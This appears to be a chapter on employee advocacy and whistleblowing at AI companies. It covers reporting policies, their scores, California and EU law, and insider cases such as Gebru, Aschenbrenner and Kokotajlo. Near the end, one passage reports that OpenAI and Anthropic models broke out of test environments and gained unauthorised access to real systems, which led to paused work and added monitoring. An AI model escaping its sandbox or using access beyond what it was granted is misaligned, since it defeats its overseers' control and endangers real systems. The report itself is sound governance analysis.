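In large technology companies, a few committed people do much of the work of raising such issues. For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 employees who described themselves as advocates for responsible AI, 16 of them at one company. Only eight had responsible AI in their job description. The others volunteered or brought it up when it became relevant to their work. The paper groups the interviewees' accounts into five obstacles and 14 strategies for dealing with them.

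| Obstacle | One way in which advocates responded |
|---|---|
| Colleagues are unaware of responsible AI | Describe an embarrassing incident that the company has already had |
| They can't see how it applies to their product | Point out that a decision they made to protect privacy already counts |
| They see advocates as opponents | Offer to help them ship a better product |
| Nobody is sure whether a product raises a concern | Write a page about that product instead of sending general guidance |
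| Nobody is sure how to fix a problem | Accept a partial fix and ask other advocates for advice |

Several advocates avoided the vocabulary of responsible AI. One talked to the product team about good design from the user's point of view. Another asked people to imagine what might go wrong a year from now, without calling it harms modelling, because that label made some of them argue against doing it. An advocate who took an issue to an executive had prepared a case about what customers wanted, but the executive kept treating it as an accusation of racism.

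Duran and colleagues cite work by Bisel and others on a wider problem, the "moral mum effect", which is people's reluctance to raise openly moral objections at work. Calling a plan unethical can sound like an attack on whoever proposed it, which is especially risky when that person is the speaker's boss. An employee may therefore tell a manager that a release has "quality issues" when they are worried that it could hurt someone. The manager may then treat it as a quality problem and decide that it can wait.

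Avoiding moral language probably helps advocates get individual fixes made, but it may slow the spread of a norm. If an engineer changes a product after a conversation about good design, colleagues see a design improvement but don't learn that someone raised an ethical concern and the team took it seriously. In Granovetter's terms, nobody's threshold has been met. Duran and colleagues cite other research suggesting that regular talk about ethics makes it easier for others to join in, particularly when leaders take part. A team lead can therefore help by using moral language first, for example by saying that she is delaying a feature because it might harm people and not only because it needs polish.

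The interviews can't show which strategies work. They record what advocates remembered saying, and the researchers did not ask the colleagues the advocates had tried to persuade. Two of the three researchers worked at Microsoft, and they interviewed employees there first because those employees trusted them to keep their answers confidential. The six people from other organisations described very similar problems, but the researchers had found them through personal contacts.

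Many advocates found the work exhausting. They did it on top of their jobs and were often refused the resources they asked for. One complained that leaders said they loved responsible AI but did not include it in the company's formal goals or give people credit for it. Another had begun to focus on colleagues who already cared, because talking to the rest was too draining. That is understandable, but it means that the teams most in need of persuasion hear from advocates least. A manager who depends on volunteers could ask them which teams they have stopped talking to, and then visit those teams herself.

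## Setting up reporting policies and protections

An advocate who can't persuade their team needs somewhere else to take the concern, and a reporting policy should identify where. It should also explain what happens after a report, because most reports are confidential and colleagues can rarely describe how earlier ones turned out. Two large AI companies have published such policies, and California and the European Union protect some of the people who use them. There is much less evidence that researchers know about the policies or trust them.

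### What a policy has to settle

A policy first has to define who may report. Contractors often help test models, and people who have left a company may talk more freely than those who still work there. If only current employees may report, the reports would leave out what both groups know.

The company has to decide which concerns it will accept. If it accepts only breaches of law or company rules, a researcher who thinks a permitted release is dangerous cannot report it. If it accepts any worry, some reports will be ordinary disagreements about the product, and someone will have to spend time sorting them. That is still safer than expecting a worried junior researcher to work out whether anyone broke a rule.

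Researchers need more than one person to report to, because their concern may be about one of them. At least one route should bypass senior executives and lead to the board. An anonymous route works better if investigators can send questions back through it. If a hotline receives the message "the pathogen test was wrong", for example, investigators need to ask which test it was and what was wrong with it. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small team. If only two people saw the test log, the project lead can guess who wrote the message, so investigators should tell the lead as little about it as they can.

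Investigators should be independent of the project but able to understand it. This is hard in AI research because the people who know a model best are often the ones who built it. A company can borrow an expert from another team, or arrange in advance for an outside specialist to help at short notice.

EU law gives organisations up to three months to tell someone who reports a concern what they have done about it. That may be reasonable for a suspicious payment, but a researcher who reports on Thursday that a release planned for Monday is dangerous needs an answer by Sunday. The policy should therefore name someone who can postpone a release while others look into the report.

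The reporter should hear what the investigators decided and why, as far as privacy allows. Someone who hears nothing may conclude that nobody read the report and tell colleagues so. The policy also has to define retaliation and list the outside bodies that staff can contact without asking permission.

### What AI companies have published

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, has campaigned for AI companies to publish their reporting policies. When AIWI wrote *AI Companies*, an appeal to the companies' leaders, only OpenAI had done so. OpenAI (2024) first published its policy that October, after an outcry over its exit agreements.

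Anthropic followed in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called the document partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and safeguarding powerful models. Anthropic (2023) records in its log of changes to those rules that it released a new version of the reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The new version added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach. The informal option is useful because a researcher who is unsure whether something counts as a breach can find out before accusing anyone.

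Other companies have published less. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers what was public by early June 2026. Google had a public code of conduct with reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation, but kept its detailed policies internal. Meta shared its whistleblower policy only with the people it covers. The index found no published whistleblower policy from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, although Alibaba's code of ethics mentions reporting rules and Mistral says it has a formal policy.

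Meta was also drafting a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Those people can act quickly, but a researcher may hesitate to report a decision that one of them made.

OpenAI (2026) replaced its first policy on 12 January with a much more detailed one, which handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently.

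| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Where to start | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or the anonymous hotline | Normal discussion at work, then Compliance or the hotline |
| First reply | Within two business days, as a goal | No deadline |
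| What reviewers decide | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| What the reporter hears | An update within 30 days in most cases, then the outcome as far as privacy allows | Notice that the review has ended |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible for some complaints, 30–45 days after the case closes | None specified |

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI comments on the earlier version, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for. The praise still seems fair for the policy's terms on misconduct, but the terms on safety concerns are noticeably weaker.

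OpenAI has a sensible reason for the difference. Whether a model is safe enough is often a matter of judgement, and the people already working on the model have the background to discuss that question. Reviewers can also pass a concern to senior leadership or to a safety committee of the board. But reviewers mainly examine how a decision was made, and a well-informed group can follow the right process and still be wrong. According to Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, NASA's staff mostly followed procedure, so a similar review might have found little to object to.

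OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and a pattern of isolating someone who raised a concern. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company can hardly avoid this exclusion, since people who report concerns sometimes do poor work too, but a resentful manager could retaliate by giving an unfairly bad review. A check after 30–45 days will often come too early to catch this, because the next review or promotion round may be months away. A company could ask someone outside the reporter's management line to approve the reporter's performance ratings for the following year.

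Staff can go to any government body authorised to receive reports, and OpenAI says they need not tell the company first. The protection for going to journalists is less clear. In a November 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a question about disclosure to outsiders gave journalists as an example. OpenAI chose the answer that its policy broadly protects such disclosure when internal channels fail, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. The January 2026 policy lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, and its EU appendix describes only limited circumstances in which the law may protect public disclosure. A researcher who had seen only the survey answer could badly misjudge the risk of calling a reporter.

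### How the policies scored

The Future of Life Institute rates reporting policies on 29 items, each scored from 0 to 10. The items cover channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, management of the system and provisions specific to AI. One item covers regular training for all employees, managers and investigators, suited to each role. In November 2025, the institute gave all eight companies it assessed a 0 for training. In July 2026, only Meta scored above 0.

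| Company | Overall, November 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Training, November 2025 | Training, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 | 10 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Not assessed | 0.5 | Not assessed | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

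The institute relies on public documents and companies' answers to its survey, and it gives a 0 whenever it has no information, so a company that scores 0 may still train some staff. Meta's large rise may partly reflect this rule, since Meta answered the survey in 2026 but not in November 2025. The sources listed for Meta's 2026 scores are its harassment policy and its survey answers, so the training may not deal with AI risks.

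Some scores are also hard to reconcile with the policies. OpenAI received 0 in July 2026 for anonymous two-way communication, although its January policy offers that through the hotline. It received 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days, but its deadline applies to misconduct, not safety concerns.

Training has little effect on the overall score. The institute appears to average the items within each of the five groups and then average the groups. A company that went from no training to excellent training would gain 10 points on one of five items in one of five groups, which adds 0.4 points overall. A manager should therefore use the individual items as a checklist and pay less attention to the total.

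In both editions, every company scored zero for monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, and for measuring how well its reporting system works. Published statistics on whistleblowing cases would help outsiders much more than additional written policy. AIWI points out that slightly more than half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published such statistics, so companies can do this without exposing anyone.

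### What the law protects

Some protections for employees who report concerns come from law, so a company can't remove them by rewriting its policy. In California, where many AI companies are based, one of the most important is Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a law or regulation. They can report it to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

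Many worries about AI involve no breach of law. SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, covers some of them. Since 1 January 2026 it has protected certain employees who report that their company's work poses a serious and specific danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53 itself. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate.

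SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The following examples assume that the employee has reasonable grounds for the concern.

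| What the employee does | Protected by SB 53? | Protected by section 1102.5? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester tells her manager that a lawful release could help someone kill hundreds of people | Yes | Probably not |
| An engineer on the payments team tells his manager the same thing | No | Probably not |
| The engineer tells the Attorney General that the company broke SB 53 | No | Yes |
| The tester tells a newspaper about the danger | No | No |

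The engineer in the second row may well be the first to notice a problem. A company can protect him by extending its own policy to all staff, as OpenAI has done, but that protection depends largely on the company keeping its promise.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company must send monthly updates on the investigation and its response to the person who made the report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. The monthly updates give these employees part of what OpenAI's terms for safety concerns leave out.

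Under both provisions, an employee who sues must show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, to a high standard, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees considerably, but they still need evidence for the first step. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that almost nobody could prove that one recent dismissal at OpenAI was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to staff. A researcher who raises a concern should keep a dated record of it, within the company's rules on confidential information.

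The European Union extended its whistleblowing rules to breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The rules come from a 2019 directive, which each member state puts into national law. They protect employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who help someone report. Organisations with at least 50 workers must provide an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may also report directly to an authority. The rules protect public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

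EU whistleblower protection depends on a breach of the AI Act, so it seems not to cover a danger that breaks no rule. This gap may be smaller than in California, because the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and ignoring one may itself be a breach. The Act's accompanying code of practice gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year.

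The United States has no equivalent federal protection for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related breaches of federal law, security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would also stop companies from using contracts to remove these rights. The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to broaden the current proposals.

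Congress could also reduce existing protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a law might remove the protections in SB 53. Section 1102.5 would more likely survive because it isn't specific to AI. Companies that put the substance of SB 53 into their own policies would at least avoid a sudden change in what their staff can report.

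### Safety teams and auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

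The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

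None of these dated commitments mentions whistleblowing, but the new bodies could make reporting easier. A safety team could supply investigators who understand the models, as long as the team doesn't answer to the executive whose product they are investigating. The board committee could receive reports about senior executives.

No company has shown that it checks how its reporting system works in practice, but an auditor could do this. The auditor could take ten closed cases and find out how long each reporter waited for an answer, whether they still work at the company, and what performance ratings they have received since. Private interviews with staff who never reported anything would also help, since some of them may have had something to report. A company still negotiating its auditor's contract could add this work to it.

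### What staff know and believe

Few staff at AI companies have said publicly what they think of their reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or that it was a trap that would make their working life harder.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or what "a large share" means. It campaigns for better protection, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to it. Some of the interviews may also predate the latest policies. The interviews show what can go wrong, but a company can't use them to estimate how many of its own staff feel this way.

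One insider said of reporting procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Publishing the policy on the open web solves this, because people can read it at home without asking anyone. At least one former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took a course on internal whistleblowing. It would be better to teach the reporting channels in the onboarding module than in an optional one, because attendance reveals nothing if everyone has to take the course.

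Another insider expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A ban on retaliation does little to calm this fear if investigators look only for firings and demotions. They could also check whether the person who made the report is still invited to the same meetings and given interesting work.

A larger survey may give better figures. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they would use. It was still open in June 2026, and AIWI planned to publish a report on the results.

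To protect respondents, AIWI made every question optional, including the one about their employer. It checks that they work at an AI company partly by asking about details only insiders would know. These choices should encourage honest answers, but they will make it harder to compare companies or to tell how well the respondents represent their colleagues. Worried staff may also be more likely to take part. A company can get a more representative picture by surveying all its own staff through an outside firm. The Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

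### How often scientists report misconduct

Health research offers a rough idea of how many problems reach officials. *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research* (Wells, 2006) describes a Gallup survey for the US Office of Research Integrity. In 2005, Gallup wrote to 4,298 lead scientists with NIH grants, only one from each department, so that no two would describe the same incident. About half replied, describing any fabrication, falsification or plagiarism they had seen in their department over the previous three academic years. Reviewers removed incidents that did not fit the official definition, which left 201 incidents seen by 164 scientists (7.4% of those who replied).

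| What happened, as far as the scientist knew | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist reported it to the institution | 49 | 24% |
| Someone else reported it | 67 | 33% |
| Nobody reported it | 75 | 37% |
| Unknown | 10 | 5% |

Officials therefore heard about 58% of the incidents. The figure would probably be lower at an AI company. About 94% of the respondents were senior researchers, who have less to fear than a newcomer. Fabrication is also a recognised offence, whereas an AI researcher may not be sure that a strange test result is a problem. The scientists may have exaggerated how often they reported, too. However, an AI company that encourages informal discussion might hear about many problems without a formal report.

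The number of reports that reach a regulator is a very poor measure of how often staff see problems. Wells's lower estimate implies about 2,325 suspected incidents a year among all NIH-funded scientists. If 58% were reported to institutions, those institutions would have heard about roughly 1,350 a year, but the Office of Research Integrity opened an average of 34 cases a year from 1994 to 2003. The gap would still be large even if the estimate were far too high. Institutions may have found many suspicions groundless, settled them locally, or ignored them.

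### Whether a policy changes conduct

The Gallup survey provides only limited evidence that misconduct policies work. Someone had reported 71% of the incidents where respondents had read their institution's policy, compared with 42% where they had not, but most of this difference comes from reports by people other than the respondents.

| Who reported the incident | Respondent had read the policy (114 incidents) | Respondent had not (36 incidents) |
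|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 29% | 22% |
| Someone else | 42% | 19% |
| Nobody | 29% | 58% |

Reading a policy can't make a colleague report something. Departments that publicise their policy may have more people who report, and scientists who know the policy may also hear more about other people's reports. Or people may look up the policy because an investigation has started nearby.

The comparison is more favorable to policies if it excludes incidents that someone else had already reported, which respondents had less reason to report themselves. Respondents who had read the policy reported 33 of the remaining 66 incidents (50%), compared with 8 of 29 (28%) for those who had not. These numbers are small, and scientists may have read the policy only after deciding to report. The results are consistent with policies helping, but they would look much the same if conscientious people were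 simply more likely both to read policies and to report incidents.

When Gallup asked the scientists what would make reporting more likely, they most often suggested protected or anonymous reporting, with 536 mentions. Training and stressing the seriousness of misconduct came second with 297, and clear policies and procedures had 177. These are opinions, but they fit what AIWI's insiders said they feared.

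A company can also improve its policy without treating its critics any better. The Future of Life Institute judged that Meta undermined its reasonable policy scores by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Staff who follow the news will notice such a case and may give it more weight than the written promise. They also need evidence that colleagues report concerns without coming to harm.

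A company can supply some of that evidence without naming anyone. SB 53 already requires large developers to share reports with their directors every quarter, so a company could prepare a shorter version for staff. It might tell them that employees raised nine safety concerns, that two led to a delayed release and one to a new test, and that reviewers disagreed with the other six, with a sentence explaining why. In a small company, even this summary could identify people, so the company may have to wait until it has several cases to combine. The people who raised the concerns should see the summary before it goes out, because they are the most likely to spot a detail that identifies them.

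## Learning from insiders' accounts of raising concerns

Until AI companies publish summaries of the concerns their staff raise, most researchers will rely on rumour and the few cases that reach the press to learn what happens to people who speak up. Those cases can't show how often speaking up leads to trouble, but some of the people involved have explained in detail what they did and what they expected to happen.

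| Case | First known step | What followed | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Asked a vice president why she had to retract a paper | Left Google soon afterwards | Whether she resigned or Google fired her |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Showed a security memo to colleagues and a few leaders | A formal warning, then dismissal | Whether he leaked confidential information |
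| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Argued with leaders about priorities | Resigned and criticised OpenAI in public | Whether OpenAI put products ahead of safety |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Refused to sign an exit agreement | OpenAI dropped the terms | What senior executives knew about them |
| Devin Kim, xAI, 2025 | Complained to his supervisors | Dismissal before a planned talk on safety | Why xAI dismissed him |
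| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT | Dismissal | Whether she discriminated against a colleague |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Announced his resignation on X | Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him | Whether Anthropic is acting responsibly |
| Three employees, OpenAI, 2026 | Were outspoken about safety, by their account | Dismissal | Why OpenAI dismissed them |

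### Timnit Gebru and Google's review of papers

Timnit Gebru was technical co-lead of a Google team that studied AI ethics and bias. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper about the environmental impact of large language models and the bias in them. Google reviews papers before its researchers submit them elsewhere, and in November a senior manager told Gebru to retract this one.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's email to an internal mailing list and the message that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent to staff after she left. Dean wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper, but that Gebru and her co-authors shared theirs only a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers then found that it ignored relevant research, such as work on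 making models more efficient.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it. In two months, they contacted her only to ask for updates. More than 30 researchers had received the draft for comment. When she asked who objected and why, she learned only that her manager could read her a confidential document.

Both accounts could be accurate, because telling the policy staff about a paper is not the same as submitting it for review. Colleagues trying to decide whether Google had treated her fairly would also need to know how strictly it enforced the two-week requirement for everyone else.

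Gebru asked Megan Kacholia, a vice president, for an explanation, and said she would plan to resign after a transition period if there was no further discussion. She then wrote to the mailing list. Google fired her by email the next day, by her account in the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). Dean told staff that she had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

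Gebru had not expected speaking up to be safe. Her email warned colleagues that people who advocate for underrepresented groups upset their leaders and get worse performance ratings. She also wrote that Google had backed off in an earlier dispute after her lawyers threatened to sue. Drawing on these experiences, she advised colleagues to stop writing internal documents and look for ways to apply pressure from outside.

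Other staff also had reasons for concern. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, linked the case to existing fears that Google suppressed criticism. Google later acknowledged some fault, which is different from admitting that it had been wrong about the paper. NDTV reports that Google promised more human resources staff and said it would grade executives on diversity goals, and that Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit.

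### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control future AI systems more capable than people. He described his dismissal on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

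The board apparently pressed OpenAI's leaders about security. The leaders were unhappy with Aschenbrenner, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board. A route to the board does little good if executives can punish people for using it.

When OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, it told employees that he had leaked information. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential in the rest, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) by 2027–2028. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not already had one for the memo.

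This is mostly Aschenbrenner's own account. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he denies the charge of sharing sensitive information. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi cautioned that nobody outside knew what the story left out, and that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week. Aschenbrenner conceded that he could have been more diplomatic. OpenAI had promoted him a few months before dismissing him, so its leaders had not always treated him as a troublemaker.

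Aschenbrenner thought it was safe to share the document because colleagues shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time. In Bicchieri's terms, he had an empirical expectation, and it may have been correct. But a tolerated custom gives employees little protection once a company decides to enforce the written rule. He said OpenAI found the document by going through his files. When most employees follow a confidentiality rule loosely, a manager who wants to fire a critic can probably find a breach. A company can reduce this risk by writing down what staff may share and with whom.

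### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. NBC Los Angeles reports that they effectively had to sign the agreement or lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

This secrecy kept staff from learning from one another. A newcomer might watch a dozen colleagues leave without complaint and conclude that they had been happy, and anyone who had signed could not correct that impression.

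Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign when he left in 2024. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still applied, but he could criticise the company.

Vox then reported on the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May and said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. Gizmodo reports that leaked documents showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature casts doubt on his claim but does not prove he had read the terms.

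Altman and two other executives answered questions at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had removed the wording from its standard contract and was releasing most former employees from their promises. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes its message to them, in which OpenAI said it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed.

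If that is true, OpenAI discouraged criticism for years with a threat it never carried out, and a manager who checked only for past punishments would have missed the problem.

Objections from staff probably contributed to the change, but they became prominent only after the press coverage. People who stayed could reasonably have concluded that a reporter can achieve in a week what colleagues had not achieved in years. The effects also spread to Anthropic. AIWI reports that the company removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

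In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal protections for whistleblowers. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from raising such concerns.

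### Jan Leike's resignation and the "Right to Warn" letter

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do on safety.

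Leike had far better access to the leadership than most researchers. A junior colleague who saw him fail to persuade them might well conclude that trying was pointless. Aschenbrenner says people on the team were frustrated, for example, that OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power for long-term safety research and used the promise to recruit staff, but then did not keep it.

Others left more quietly. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, and that those who left seemed to be "individually giving up". The figures are his estimate, and some people may have left for ordinary reasons. But if the people most willing to object leave first, colleagues who speak up only after others do will wait longer for someone to start.

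On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one exists.

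The signatures suggest who felt safe.

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI had dropped its exit terms 12 days before the letter, yet none of its current employees signed by name. The letter says that some signatories feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry", so they had drawn conclusions from what happened to other people, including at other companies. Neel Nanda, the only current DeepMind employee on the list, signed by name. One person's willingness to be named is too little evidence to show that DeepMind tolerated dissent better than OpenAI.

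### Dismissals in 2025 and 2026

In later disputes, the employee blames the dismissal on speaking up, and the company cites another reason. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026, saying she had discriminated against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to CNN (2026). She had opposed the company's planned adult mode and, Tech Brew (2026) reports, had raised concerns about child exploitation.

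In October, Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three other former OpenAI employees say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

Devin Kim, a former xAI employee, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety as it developed its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes his lawsuit, in which he alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety. The complaint gives only his side, and he stands to gain if he wins.

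Someone who speaks up may also have broken a rule, and a company may punish that breach more severely because the person spoke up. Colleagues could judge this better if they knew how the company treated others who did the same thing. Suppose 20 people have sent drafts to outside researchers without permission. If the company warns 19 of them and dismisses the one who criticised its security, the others will conclude that the criticism led to the dismissal. If it warns all 20, the critic has little reason to complain of unfair treatment. Before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a concern, a company could ask someone outside that person's management line to compare the penalty with earlier ones for the same offence.

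### Speaking up and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two current Anthropic employees then publicly backed some of his claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks said he was not speaking for the company.

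These posts are better evidence of openness than a favourable survey answer, because both men posted publicly under their own names. They also contrast clearly with the anonymous OpenAI signatures two years earlier. But Hubinger and Marks lead teams, and Anthropic's leaders often warn about the dangers of AI. Agreeing that the technology is dangerous is much less risky there than saying that next week's release is unsafe. The posts do not show whether a junior engineer could call a release unsafe, even in private.

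In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. Each of them ran less risk than someone acting alone, because a company can hardly dismiss hundreds of people for signing a letter.

Nolan suggests that these growing concerns were partly why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. But both companies also had a strong reason to pause because their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The letter may have helped, but these incidents alone could explain a pause. Nolan says the pauses affected training, but Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, says the companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

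The change to OpenAI's exit agreements remains the clearest case of a company giving way to an insider's objection, and even that case involved the press. Public accounts include hardly any examples of researchers who raised a concern privately, persuaded a manager and kept working. Such cases are probably heavily underreported, because the people involved have little reason to contact a reporter.

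### Where people found the confidence to object

Gebru's email, Aschenbrenner's interview and the "Right to Warn" letter don't describe a course or mentor that taught anyone to speak up. This is weak evidence against training, because nobody asked these insiders how they had learned to object. A course might also have helped someone find the right channel, and if the manager then fixed the problem, there would have been no story to publish.

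Personal conviction is much more prominent. Aschenbrenner traced his independence to leaving school in Germany early and moving to the United States for university. He said this taught him that he could do what seemed right even if most people disagreed. Similarly, many of the researchers Satalkar and Shaw interviewed in Switzerland traced their integrity to their upbringing or character.

Aschenbrenner also learned from a bad example. Before OpenAI, he worked for a foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later exposed as a fraud. Bankman-Fried was unhappy when Aschenbrenner told him that some grants weren't cost-effective. Aschenbrenner concluded that he should pay attention to the character of the people he worked for. He still raised objections, knowing that powerful people can react badly to criticism.

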